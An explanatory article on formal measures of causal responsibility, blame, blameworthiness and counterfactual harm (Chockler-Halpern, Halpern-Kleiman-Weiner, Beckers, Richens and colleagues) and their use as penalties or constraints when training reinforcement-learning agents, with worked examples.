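# Degrees of causal responsibility and blame as training signals for AI agents

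## Causal models, actual causes and reward: the background

Degrees of causal responsibility and blame are numbers that express how far an agent's action contributed to an outcome. They are calculated from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that determine each variable from the others, so that "what if" questions have definite answers. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed such scores in 2004. Halpern (2014) recounts in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that earlier definitions had treated causation as all or nothing. Much of this work aims to make sense of human judgements in law and ethics, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) argued in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that AI agents will need some way to evaluate moral responsibility. A further step is to use the scores to train an agent.

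Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot by giving it points for delivering goods, and the robot adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. One day a shelf falls while other robots and several people are working around it. The designer wants to penalise the robot only for its own part in the accident. The easy option is an outcome penalty, which deducts points whenever a shelf falls, whoever caused it. Many of those accidents will have nothing to do with the robot, so penalising it for them makes its training signal noisier without teaching it anything. And where a shelf would have fallen anyway, the robot loses no extra points by being the one that pushes it. To do better, the designer needs a test of causation that a computer can apply to one accident at a time.

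### Structural causal models

Blame for an accident depends on what caused that particular accident, not just on general claims such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Philosophers call this actual causation. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example that a car's faulty brakes caused a crash, not the rain or the drunken driver. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), use the equations of a causal model to record general knowledge about what tends to cause what, and then use a definition of actual cause to pick out the causes of a single event. This separation is also their answer to the objection that defining causes with a causal model is circular.

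A causal model has exogenous and endogenous variables. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and a full list of those values is called the context. Each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value based on the values of the other variables.

The standard example in this literature has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. In the variant Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, Suzy throws and the bottle shatters, while Billy waits with a rock he would have thrown if she had not. Three endogenous variables describe the story, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: *ST* (Suzy throws), *BT* (Billy throws) and *BS* (the bottle shatters). An exogenous variable *U* stands for whatever made Suzy decide to throw.

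- *ST* = *U*
- *BT* = 1 − *ST*
- *BS* = max(*ST*, *BT*)

In the actual context *U* = 1. Solving the equations in order gives *ST* = 1, *BT* = 0 and *BS* = 1.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If someone holds Suzy's arm, *ST* = 0 replaces *ST* = *U*. Billy's equation then gives *BT* = 1, and the bottle still shatters. If someone instead forces Billy to throw, *BT* = 1 replaces his equation and *ST* stays at 1, because Suzy's equation does not contain *BT*. The equals sign therefore works like an assignment in a computer program, with influence running from the right-hand side to the left, rather than like the symmetrical equals sign of algebra.

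Solving in order requires that no variable influence itself through a loop. Such loops are common in warehouses (the robot swerves because a worker stepped back, and the worker stepped back because the robot swerved), but Halpern and Pearl point out that a modeller can remove them by time-stamping each event. Other assumptions are harder to remove. In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) criticise the standard framework for banning loops and for assuming that nothing inside the model affects the exogenous variables. They propose a theory of counterfactuals that does not start from interventions. Chockler and Halpern's scores are based on structural models, so they depend on the standard framework's assumptions.

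### Why the plain test fails

The simplest test of actual causation goes back at least to David Hume in 1748, and lawyers use it as the but-for test. Under this test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. The test gives the wrong answer for Suzy. Hers is the only rock that touched the bottle, yet by the but-for test she did not break it, because without her throw Billy would have stepped in and the bottle would still have shattered.

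Philosophers call this preemption, where one event brings about the outcome but a backup would have done so otherwise. The test also fails under overdetermination, where two events each suffice. If lightning and an arsonist's match both set fire to a dry forest, and either alone would have burned it down, neither passes the test. This is a serious defect for the warehouse, because a penalty based on the but-for test would let the robot push over shelves unpenalized whenever another machine was ready to do the same.

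### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl's remedy was to test whether the outcome depends on the act under a contingency, in which other variables are changed or frozen at their actual values. An outcome that did not depend on the act as things stood may depend on it once certain other facts are held fixed. Halpern's 2015 paper gives a modified definition that allows only freezing.

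Write *M* for the model, *u* for the context and φ for the outcome. The expression (*M*, *u*) ⊨ ψ means that ψ is true in that model and context, and [*X* ← *x*′]ψ means that ψ would be true after an intervention setting *X* to *x*′. *X* may be one variable or several. Then *X* = *x* is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *X* = *x* and (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ. Both the supposed cause and the outcome really happened.
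- **AC2.** There is a set *W* of endogenous variables, with actual values *w*, and an alternative value *x*′ such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ. If *X* had been different while the variables in *W* stayed as they actually were, the outcome would not have occurred.
- **AC3.** *X* is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too.

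When *W* is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is also a cause under the definition.

AC1 holds for Suzy's throw because she threw and the bottle shattered. For AC2, we put *BT* into *W*. Billy did not throw, so *BT* stays at 0 when we change *ST* to 0.

| Case | *ST* | *BT* | *BS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set *ST* to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
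| Set *ST* to 0, hold *BT* at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the bottle survives, so AC2 holds. AC3 also holds because Suzy's throw is a single event, with no parts to remove, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's waiting is not an actual cause, because the bottle still shatters when *BT* is changed to 1, whichever other variables are held fixed.

Halpern justifies holding Billy fixed at not throwing, even though one of the equations has him throwing whenever Suzy does not, on the grounds that people who blame Suzy point to what actually happened. For the same reason, the definition allows variables to be frozen only at the values they actually took.

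The example also shows a possible problem for training. Suppose Suzy pays a fine whenever her action is an actual cause of the bottle breaking. If she holds back, Billy throws and the bottle breaks, but by the same three conditions her holding back is not a cause. The fine therefore gives her a reason not to throw, which neither an outcome penalty nor a but-for penalty does. Since the bottle breaks whether or not she throws, the fine is useful if the designer wants to improve Suzy's conduct, but not if the aim is to keep bottles whole.

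Much also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw and Suzy's rock arrives first. In a model with only *ST*, *BT* and *BS*, the two throwers are interchangeable, and no definition based on the equations can distinguish them. Halpern adds a variable for each rock hitting the intact bottle, with Billy's rock hitting only if Suzy's does not. Billy's rock did not hit, so the test may hold that fact fixed, and it then identifies Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's. Halpern concluded in 2014 that the model needs some variable whose value depends on which event was the real cause, much as a court looks at which side of the body a bullet entered. Likewise, in the warehouse, somebody has to record which machine touched the shelf.

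Omissions can also be causes, because "did not act" is a value of a variable like any other. In an example from Halpern, a doctor forgets to treat Billy for an illness, and this failure is a cause of Billy still being sick the next day. Similarly, a robot that stands by while a shelf tips over may be penalized, provided that the model includes a variable for whether the robot intervenes.

### The older version

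The 2005 definition has a looser AC2, which lets the variables in *W* take values they did not actually have. As a safeguard, the outcome must still occur with *X* at its actual value, whichever variables in *W* are set to their new values and whichever of the remaining variables are set back to their actual ones. This is meant to stop the test from creating a causal process that never took place.

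Halpern and Pearl allowed non-actual values because they thought that only freezing variables at their actual values would miss some genuine causes. In the burning forest example, if the arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would depend on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause under the 2005 definition. The match is a cause by the same reasoning. The modified definition does not allow the match to be set to a non-actual value, so only the lightning and match together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern proved that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the 2005 definition, but the reverse does not hold.

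Halpern's example of two polluters shows how the choice of definition could affect who is penalised. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60. The fish die, and 80 kilograms would have been enough to kill them. Under the modified definition only A is a cause, because A's load kills the fish whatever B does, while B's load alone would not have killed them. Under the 2005 definition, whether B is a cause depends on how much A could have dumped. If A could dump only 0 or 100 kilograms, B is not a cause. If A could also have dumped 50, B is a cause, because with A at 50 the fish die only if B dumps as well. In that case, a score that gives zero to non-causes will penalise B under the 2005 definition but not under the modified one. Halpern admits that the right answer is unclear, and says the law would typically treat B as having contributed.

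### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the designer specifies what the agent should want and leaves it to find out how to behave, as Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts the central idea. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum

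*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 15 steps from now is worth about 0.86. The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

Such an environment is close to a structural causal model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview by Kevin Murphy, writes the next state as a deterministic function of the current state, the action and random noise, a form that it notes causality researchers call a structural equation model. The noise corresponds to the context. To find out whether the robot's left turn at step 40 brought down the shelf, one would keep the noise from that run, change the action at step 40, hold the chosen facts fixed and solve the equations forward. A designer who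 owns the simulator and has stored its random numbers can do this exactly. In a real warehouse, the designer knows neither the function nor the noise and has to estimate both.

### Shaping, penalty or constraint

Suppose the designer wants to train the robot with a causal score. The robot gets a reward of 10 for a careful delivery and 12 for a shortcut that always brings down a shelf. The causal score is 1 for the shortcut and 0 for the careful route.

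Reward shaping means adding a term to the reward to speed up learning. In the strict, potential-based form, the extra term is γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where Φ assigns a number to each state and the agent moves from *s* to *s*′. Terms of this form leave the best policies unchanged, so the robot would still learn to take the shortcut, perhaps sooner. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a paper on obstacle avoidance, avoids the word "shaping" because its added cost, which depends on the agent's position, is meant to change the best path so that it keeps a margin from obstacles. *MC-CPO* (2026), a paper on tutoring software, uses "reward shaping" more loosely, for a fixed deduction from the reward that can change the best policy.

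With such a penalty, the robot receives its reward minus λ times the score, for some weight λ. The shortcut still yields more than the careful route if λ is below 2, and less if λ is above 2. The designer has to choose a large enough λ, usually without knowing the threshold. *MC-CPO* describes what can happen when the weight is too small. Its tutoring program is rewarded for keeping students engaged and penalized for harm to their learning, and exploiting the reward can remain the best policy where engagement outweighs the penalty.

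With a constraint, the designer leaves the score out of the reward and instead sets a limit, *d*, on its expected total. The agent maximises its return from the task among the policies that stay within that limit. If *d* is 0.1 per delivery, the robot may take the shortcut one time in ten, for an average return of 10.2. The designer has to decide how many fallen shelves are acceptable rather than how many points each one is worth. Because the limit applies to the average, some shelves may still fall.

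Penalties can also enforce a constraint, by penalising only the amount over the limit. *CSPO* (2026), on safe reinforcement learning, explains that with smooth penalty functions the penalised problem typically matches the constrained one exactly only as the penalty weight goes to infinity, and that large weights make the learning signal noisier and the agent overcautious.

### Side effects

Designers can also make an agent careful without judging who caused what, for example by penalizing side effects. A side effect is a change the agent makes to the world during a task that the task does not require. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because its reward does not depend on the vase. A side-effect penalty lowers the agent's reward for making such changes, or for losing more of its own future options than the task requires. Designers do not have to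 think of vases beforehand, whereas they must name an outcome φ before they can apply the Halpern-Pearl definition. However, side effects and harm only partly overlap. Moving a chair out of the way is a side effect and may hurt nobody, while a robot that carries out an order to deliver the wrong medicine does harm by completing its task.

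## Scores for a single agent: responsibility, blame, blameworthiness and harm

Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, an agent either is a cause of an outcome or is not, which is a coarse basis for a penalty. Suppose five robots lean on a shelf at once, and any one of them could have toppled it. Under the 2005 definition, each of the five is a cause of the fall, and so is a robot that topples a shelf on its own. A designer may want to penalize the lone robot more, and may also care about what a robot could have foreseen, what else it could have done and how much damage the fall did. Researchers have proposed several scores, which differ mainly in which of these factors they count.

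### Degree of responsibility

The oldest of the scores comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). It measures how far the actual situation was from one in which the outcome would have depended on the act. An act that did not cause the outcome scores 0. An act that did cause it scores

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that would have to take different values before the outcome depended on the act. If the outcome depended on the act as things stood, *k* is 0 and the score is 1. Each of the five robots scores 1/5, because the other four would have to stand back before the fifth made a difference.

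Chockler and Halpern's example is a vote among eleven people. If Mr. B beats Mr. G 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have changed the result by switching, so each scores 1. If Mr. B wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before one more switch could change the result. So *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each would score 1/501. People who voted for the loser score 0 for the winner's victory, since their votes did not cause it.

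The score is based on an early version of the Halpern-Pearl definition which, like the 2005 version, lets a contingency change other people's votes. Under the modified definition, no single vote in an 11–0 win is a cause, but any six votes together are. Dividing 1 by the size of that group also gives 1/6, so the choice of version does not affect the score in this example.

Freezing a variable at its actual value does not add to *k*. This affects Suzy's score when she and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and hers arrives first. If the model does not record whose rock hit, the bottle's breaking depends on Suzy's throw only once Billy's is changed, so she scores 1/2. If the model does record it, freezing the fact that Billy's rock did not hit is enough to create that dependence, and Suzy scores 1. But that contingency is odd, because in it Billy, who never misses, throws at an intact bottle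 and misses. Chockler and Halpern let the modeller declare such combinations not "allowable", which returns Suzy's score to 1/2. A designer who sets penalties in proportion to this score could therefore double or halve the penalty for the same throw through a seemingly minor modelling choice.

To use the score, the designer has to supply a causal model, the facts of the case and the outcome, but no probabilities or list of costs. Its creators say "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and suggest also using it to measure fault tolerance in engineering. If every component responsible for keeping a system running scores 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two.

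They also sketch a weighted version for contributions of unequal size. Each variable gets a weight, and the score becomes the weight of the act divided by that weight plus the weight of the other variables in the contingency, chosen to make their total as small as possible. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch can bear only 50. Either load would have brought it down, so the unweighted score is 1/2 each. With pounds as weights, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. (In the paper the porch can bear 999 pounds, and the paper gives each person 1/2. That looks like a slip. The porch would have stood without either load, so by the definition both score 1, and weights do not change this.)

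### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility takes everything relevant as known. A robot that pushes a box onto a worker whom no sensor could have detected scores 1, exactly like a robot that saw the worker and pushed anyway. Chockler and Halpern deal with this by averaging. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible before acting:

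blame = Σ Pr(*M*, *u*) × (degree of responsibility in (*M*, *u*) once the agent has acted)

Each situation consists of a causal model *M* and a context *u*. The agent can therefore be unsure about how the world works, such as a drug's side effects, and about the facts, such as a patient's blood pressure.

In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1, and the other nine have 0. All ten have degree of blame 1/10. The two scores can differ completely. A marksman who was wrongly certain of having blanks would have responsibility 1 and blame 0, and the scores would be reversed for one who was wrongly certain of having the live bullet.

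A longer example shows the arithmetic. Suzy is about to throw a rock and thinks four situations equally likely.

| Situation | Probability | Suzy's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Billy has already broken the bottle | 1/4 | 0 |
| Billy throws extra hard and both rocks hit together | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Billy throws, but Suzy's rock hits first | 1/4 | 1 |
| Billy does not throw | 1/4 | 1 |

Her degree of blame is 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 5/8. If the modeller rules out the contingency in which Billy misses an intact bottle, the third situation contributes only 1/8 and the total falls to 1/2.

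The formula does not specify whose probabilities to use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient has high blood pressure and dies from a drug's side effects. The doctor had never heard of these side effects and so assigned zero probability to any situation in which the drug kills the patient. Relative to those beliefs, the doctor's degree of blame is 0. A lawyer would argue that the literature documents the danger, and that the doctor should have known of it and measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor should have had. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, the doctor had been sent material containing the warning but was too lazy to read it. They think the doctor's own probabilities are clearly the wrong ones to use in that case, as are those of a driver who has had several beers and thinks an accident is unlikely.

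A third candidate is the set of beliefs it is reasonable to hold after the event. Suppose Joe sprays insecticide on a cornfield, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone is ill, there is a 10% chance that the spraying will cause a cold the neighbour would not otherwise have caught, so the expected damage is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one in three chance that the spraying caused it, so Joe's share of the damage is $100. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories have used all three sets of beliefs. For training, the before and after versions give the same average charge, because $100 in 30% of cases is $30 per spraying. But the charge after the event varies more, so it is a noisier training signal.

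The agent's actual beliefs are a poor basis for a penalty. An agent that never learned that shelves can fall would never be to blame for a fallen shelf. The designer may also be unable to find out what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI system acts on some internal model of the world, and proves that its behaviour alone does not reveal how much harm it expects its decisions to do. In one example, a medical system's record of treatments and results fits two internal models equally well, yet the models imply opposite treatment choices once a second drug holds the patient's blood pressure at a fixed level. The designer will therefore usually have to supply the probabilities, and so judge the agent by what it should have believed.

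### Degree of blameworthiness

Neither the responsibility score nor the blame score accounts for the agent's alternatives and their drawbacks. Chockler and Halpern left this out on purpose. In their example, Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible also depends on the alternatives and their likely results.

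Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner put the alternatives at the centre. They set contingencies aside and compare probabilities. If the agent does *a* when it could have done *a*′, the difference this makes to the outcome φ is

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if *a*) − Pr(φ if *a*′))

They then reduce δ if the alternative would have cost the agent more. With *c* for the expected cost of an action, the degree of blameworthiness of *a* relative to *a*′ is

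δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

The degree of blameworthiness of *a* itself is the largest value this takes over all the alternatives.

The cost factor handles cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, but did nothing. The difference in probability is 1, the largest possible, but most people would not blame Bob. The designer picks a number *N* larger than the cost of any available action. If *N* is huge, the fraction is close to 1 and costs hardly affect the score. If *N* is only just above the cost of Bob's sacrifice, and doing nothing has zero cost, Bob's score is close to 0. Costs can include effort, time and emotional strain as well as danger, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice of which variables count as costs is partly up to the modeller.

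In their lever example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with probability only 0.2. An agent who does nothing has blameworthiness 0 for the five deaths, since nothing could have prevented them. For the sixth death, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, provided that pulling the lever has no extra cost. If its cost is 30 higher than that of doing nothing and *N* is 100, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. An agent who passes up a better action is blameworthy for an outcome only if that action would have made that particular outcome less likely.

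The designer has to choose the outcome φ and the list of actions with equal care. If φ is "somebody dies", its probability is 1 with or without the lever, so an agent that lets the sixth person die scores 0. Suppose the agent could also have shouted a warning that would have saved all six with no downside. Doing nothing then scores 1 for every death, but only if the designer listed shouting as an action.

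The score depends only on probabilities before the act, so a drunk driver who gets home safely is as blameworthy for the risk of an accident as one who hits a pedestrian. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as one ingredient of moral responsibility, alongside actual causation and intention, and they define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome by an action when some other action would suit the agent at least as well if the outcome would be the same whatever the agent did. The blameworthiness score does not depend on intention, so someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for that one death, even though the aim was to save the five. A designer who wants to treat side effects more leniently than intended harm has to add that distinction separately.

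The formula gives the wrong result for good outcomes. If Bob could have shot Tom but does nothing, and Tom lives, the largest difference over all alternatives is 1, so Bob would get full credit for not killing Tom. For praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare the action only with a default action, typically doing nothing. They also raise the score for acts that require sacrifice and set it to 0 when the agent did not intend the good outcome. So a designer who wants to reward good deeds as well as penalize bad ones needs a default action and a model of the agent's intentions.

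### Lowering the chance of the outcome first, and of causing it second

An agent's blameworthiness is 0 when the outcome is certain whatever the agent does. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, each sure that the other will fire. Neither can change the probability of death, so both score 0. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), finds it unacceptable that nobody is responsible for such a death. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees had proposed a different test, under which an agent is responsible if it caused the outcome and knowingly failed to minimise the probability of causing it. Both assassins fail to minimise that probability, because an assassin who holds fire is certain not to cause the death.

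On its own, however, that test can favour the more dangerous action. In Beckers's counterexample, a bomb explodes if either of two switches is on. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will turn on the first switch, and turns on the second, which makes the explosion certain. The detonators are wired so that, if the first switch is on, one of them works only if the second is off. Leaving the second switch off can therefore help to cause the explosion. It has a 60% chance of being a cause, while turning the switch on has only a 40% chance. By the test of Braham and van Hees, the assassin therefore acted rightly, even though turning on the switch guaranteed the explosion.

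Beckers concludes that an agent should first make the outcome as unlikely as possible and then, among the actions that do this equally well, choose one that is least likely to cause it. Call that action *a*″. If the agent did *a* and is responsible for the outcome at all, the degree of responsibility is

[Pr(φ if *a*) − Pr(φ if *a*″)] + α × max(0, Pr(*a* causes φ) − Pr(*a*″ causes φ))

where α is a weight for the second aim. The assassin with the bomb scores (1 − 0.6) + α × 0 = 0.4, because the difference in the chance of causing the explosion is negative and the formula ignores it. Each of the two assassins who were sure of each other scores 0 + α × 1 = α. The agent's beliefs can also separate people who did the same thing. Suppose one assassin almost always shoots and the other almost never does, both know this about each other, and on this occasion both shoot. If the probabilities are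 0.9 and 0.1, the reliable assassin scores 0.9 + α and the unreliable one 0.1 + α, since only the reliable one had good reason to think that the death depended on firing.

The score is 0 unless the act actually caused the outcome. Beckers uses his own definition of causation because he thinks the Halpern-Pearl definition counts some acts as causes that are not. Under his definition, a chain of steps must lead from the act to the outcome, and each step must be a necessary part of some set of facts that guaranteed the next. Some other act must also be available that would not have produced the outcome along the same chain. The designer has to supply this or another test for causation, together with the probabilities and α.

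The value of α determines Suzy's score in the earlier case where Billy is waiting to throw. If Suzy knows that Billy will throw whenever she does not, her throw doesn't change the bottle's chance of breaking, and she scores exactly α. A designer who cares only about whether bottles break can set α to 0. A small positive α gives Suzy some incentive not to break the bottle herself, without ever making it worthwhile for her to let more bottles break in order to cause fewer of the breakages.

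### Counterfactual harm

All these scores treat the outcome as either happening or not. A scratched box and a crushed foot count the same unless the designer lists them as separate outcomes and gives each its own weight. Two research groups have instead defined harm as an amount, measured by the utility the affected person loses.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a standard view in philosophy, that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They generalise "without it" to a default action, ā, which the designer chooses. After the agent has done *a* in circumstances *x* with result *y*, the harm is

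*h* = Σ Pr(*y*\* would have followed ā, given *a*, *x* and *y*) × max(0, *U*(ā, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*))

where the sum runs over the possible results *y*\* of the default action and *U* is the utility of the person affected. In words: given everything that happened, work out what the default action would have led to in this same case, and count the loss wherever that would have been better. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Before acting, the agent can take the expected value of *h* over the possible results. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default action. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore willing to do one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit.

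Their main example concerns a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. They compute the harm using a model with three independent hidden traits: 50% of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2.

- Under Treatment 1, a patient dies only by being both resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. None of these patients would have survived untreated, so the expected harm is 0.
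- Under Treatment 2, the allergic 20% die. Half of them are robust and would have recovered if left alone, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Both treatments save 80% of patients, so counting survivors cannot distinguish them. The difference appears only in a causal model of what would have happened to the same patient without treatment.

The result also depends on the default action. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, she does not harm him, because the natural default is that she keeps them. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, keeping them does harm him, because the natural default is that she hands them over. A passer-by who fails to treat a dying patient does no harm compared with doing nothing, but a doctor who ought to have given Treatment 1 and didn't does harm compared with giving it. Richens and colleagues regard this dependence as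 a strength, since an action can only be judged harmful relative to an alternative. However, the default action always has harm 0, which a designer has to bear in mind when choosing it.

In its basic form, the definition has the same weakness as the but-for test. If Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Bob is no worse off for Alice's theft, so the harm is 0. Richens and colleagues offer a second form, which counts only the effects along causal paths chosen by the designer. If the designer excludes the effect of Alice's theft on what Eve does, the calculation assumes that Eve still wouldn't have stolen the clubs if Alice hadn't, and Alice's harm is their full value. Calculating harm therefore requires a causal model, a utility function, a default action and, for the second form, a choice of paths.

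### The causal account of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build on the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and so do not need to choose paths. Instead of a default action they use a default utility, *d*, which is roughly how well off the person could expect to be. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- **H1.** The person's actual utility is below *d*.
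- **H2.** There is some alternative such that doing the action rather than the alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

For "strict" harm, they add a third condition, H3, that switching to the alternative with nothing frozen would not have left the person worse off.

Under this account too, Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her clubs, since Bob had no reason to expect them and his utility is not below the default. In the paper's version, which uses Batman and Robin, withholding the clubs becomes a harm if Robin is Batman's long-serving caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season, because the default is then higher. The paper's tipping example makes the same point. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

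Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the conditions into an amount. If the actual outcome is *o* and the action caused it rather than the better outcome *o*′, the harm is

max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*))

and the agent's score is the largest such value over all the alternatives. The shortfall runs from the default or from the best that the agent could have brought about, whichever is lower. For instance, Alice's restaurant bill is $100, a tip of *t* dollars has utility *t*/100, and the default is the customary 20%, or 0.2. Alice has only $5 in her wallet and tips $1. The harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, rather than 0.19, because she could not have tipped $20. If she had $30, a tip of $20 and a tip of $30 would both do no harm, although the waiter would prefer $30. To cover benefits, the authors replace *d* with an interval. Outcomes below it are harms, outcomes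 above it are benefits, and outcomes inside it are neither.

Changing the default can reverse a decision. Suppose a patient can take a drug that keeps a disease stable, with utility 0.5, or have an operation. The operation has a 90% chance of restoring full health, with utility 1, and a 10% chance of causing death, with utility 0. If the default is full health, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.45 for the drug and 0.05 for the operation. If the patient has long been used to living on the drug and the default is 0.5, the expected harm is 0 for the drug and still 0.05 for the operation. An agent that minimises harm would therefore choose the operation in the first case and the drug in the second.

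The condition for strict harm, H3, matters more than the paper's remark that it "rarely plays a role" suggests. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car is about to hit a stationary car and steers into a safety fence instead. The driver, Bob, has a minor injury (utility 0.5), where the collision would have injured him severely (utility 0). The default is no injury (utility 1). With the absence of a collision held fixed, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him by 0.5. Had the car not swerved, the harm would have been the difference between the severe and the minor injury, which is also 0.5. Training a car to minimise this number would therefore not favour the fence over the collision. If only strict harm counts, the swerve scores 0 and the collision 0.5, so a designer should keep H3. Counterfactual harm, with "do nothing" as the default action, also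 gives 0 for the swerve.

The two accounts also disagree about the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default, since good treatments exist. Treatment 2 then causes every death that follows it, even when the disease would have killed the patient anyway, so its harm is 0.2. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients, and 80% of those would have survived under Treatment 2, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The same method gives 0.46 for leaving patients untreated, because half of them die and one treatment or the other would have saved 92% of those.

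| Policy | Patients who recover | Counterfactual harm (default action: no treatment) | Causal account (default utility: cured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Beckers and colleagues object to the zero in the first row because it implies that a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, so an agent concerned only with harm would choose no treatment over Treatment 2. This objection is weaker for an agent that also values recovery. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the expected utility, and on these numbers giving no treatment scores higher than Treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues object to the 0.16 because it compares each patient's outcome with the outcome under the best treatment for that patient, which a doctor who cannot see the hidden traits cannot identify.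 Medical trials usually measure harm against a placebo instead.

The better choice between a default action and a default utility probably depends on what happens if the agent does nothing. If a warehouse robot can safely stand still, "do nothing" is a sensible default action, and the robot is penalized only for making matters worse. If people will suffer unless the agent acts, a default utility penalizes it for standing by. Both accounts face counterexamples in which they seem to blame or excuse the wrong agent.

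When the facts are uncertain, Beckers and colleagues multiply the harm in each possible context by a weight that depends on the context's probability, then add up the results. If the weight is the probability itself, the sum is ordinary expected harm. Other weights can mimic how people ignore some tiny risks, such as a fatal accident on a routine drive, and exaggerate others, such as terrorism. An agent trained with such weights would acquire the same distortions, so it may be better to use the probabilities themselves unless the aim is to match public attitudes.

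The table lists what each score requires. Backward-looking scores apply to a single case after the event, while forward-looking scores use probabilities from before the act.

| Score | What the designer supplies | Range | Looks back or ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | Causal model, facts of the case, outcome | 0 to 1 | Back |
| Degree of blame (Chockler and Halpern) | The same, with probabilities over models and contexts in place of the facts | 0 to 1 | Ahead; back if the probabilities date from after the event |
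| Degree of blameworthiness (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | Outcome, probabilities, list of actions, their costs, *N* | 0 to 1 | Ahead |
| Degree of responsibility (Beckers) | Causal model, facts, outcome, test of causation, probabilities, list of actions, α | 0 to 1 + α | Both: the act must have caused the outcome, and probabilities fix the amount |
| Counterfactual harm (Richens and colleagues) | Causal model with probabilities, utilities, default action, sometimes a choice of paths | 0 upwards, in units of utility | Back for one case; ahead as an expected value |
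| Causal account of harm (Beckers and colleagues) | Causal model, facts or probabilities, utilities, default utility, list of actions | 0 upwards, in units of utility | Back for one case; ahead as a weighted sum |

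## Dividing responsibility among several agents

Each of these scores is calculated for one agent at a time, and the scores of several agents need not add up to a fixed total. In the 11–0 vote, the eleven scores of 1/6 sum to 11/6, and in the 6–5 vote, the six scores of 1 sum to 6. A designer who penalised a team of robots this way would deduct more than three times as many points for the 6–5 vote as for the 11–0 vote, although the outcome is the same.

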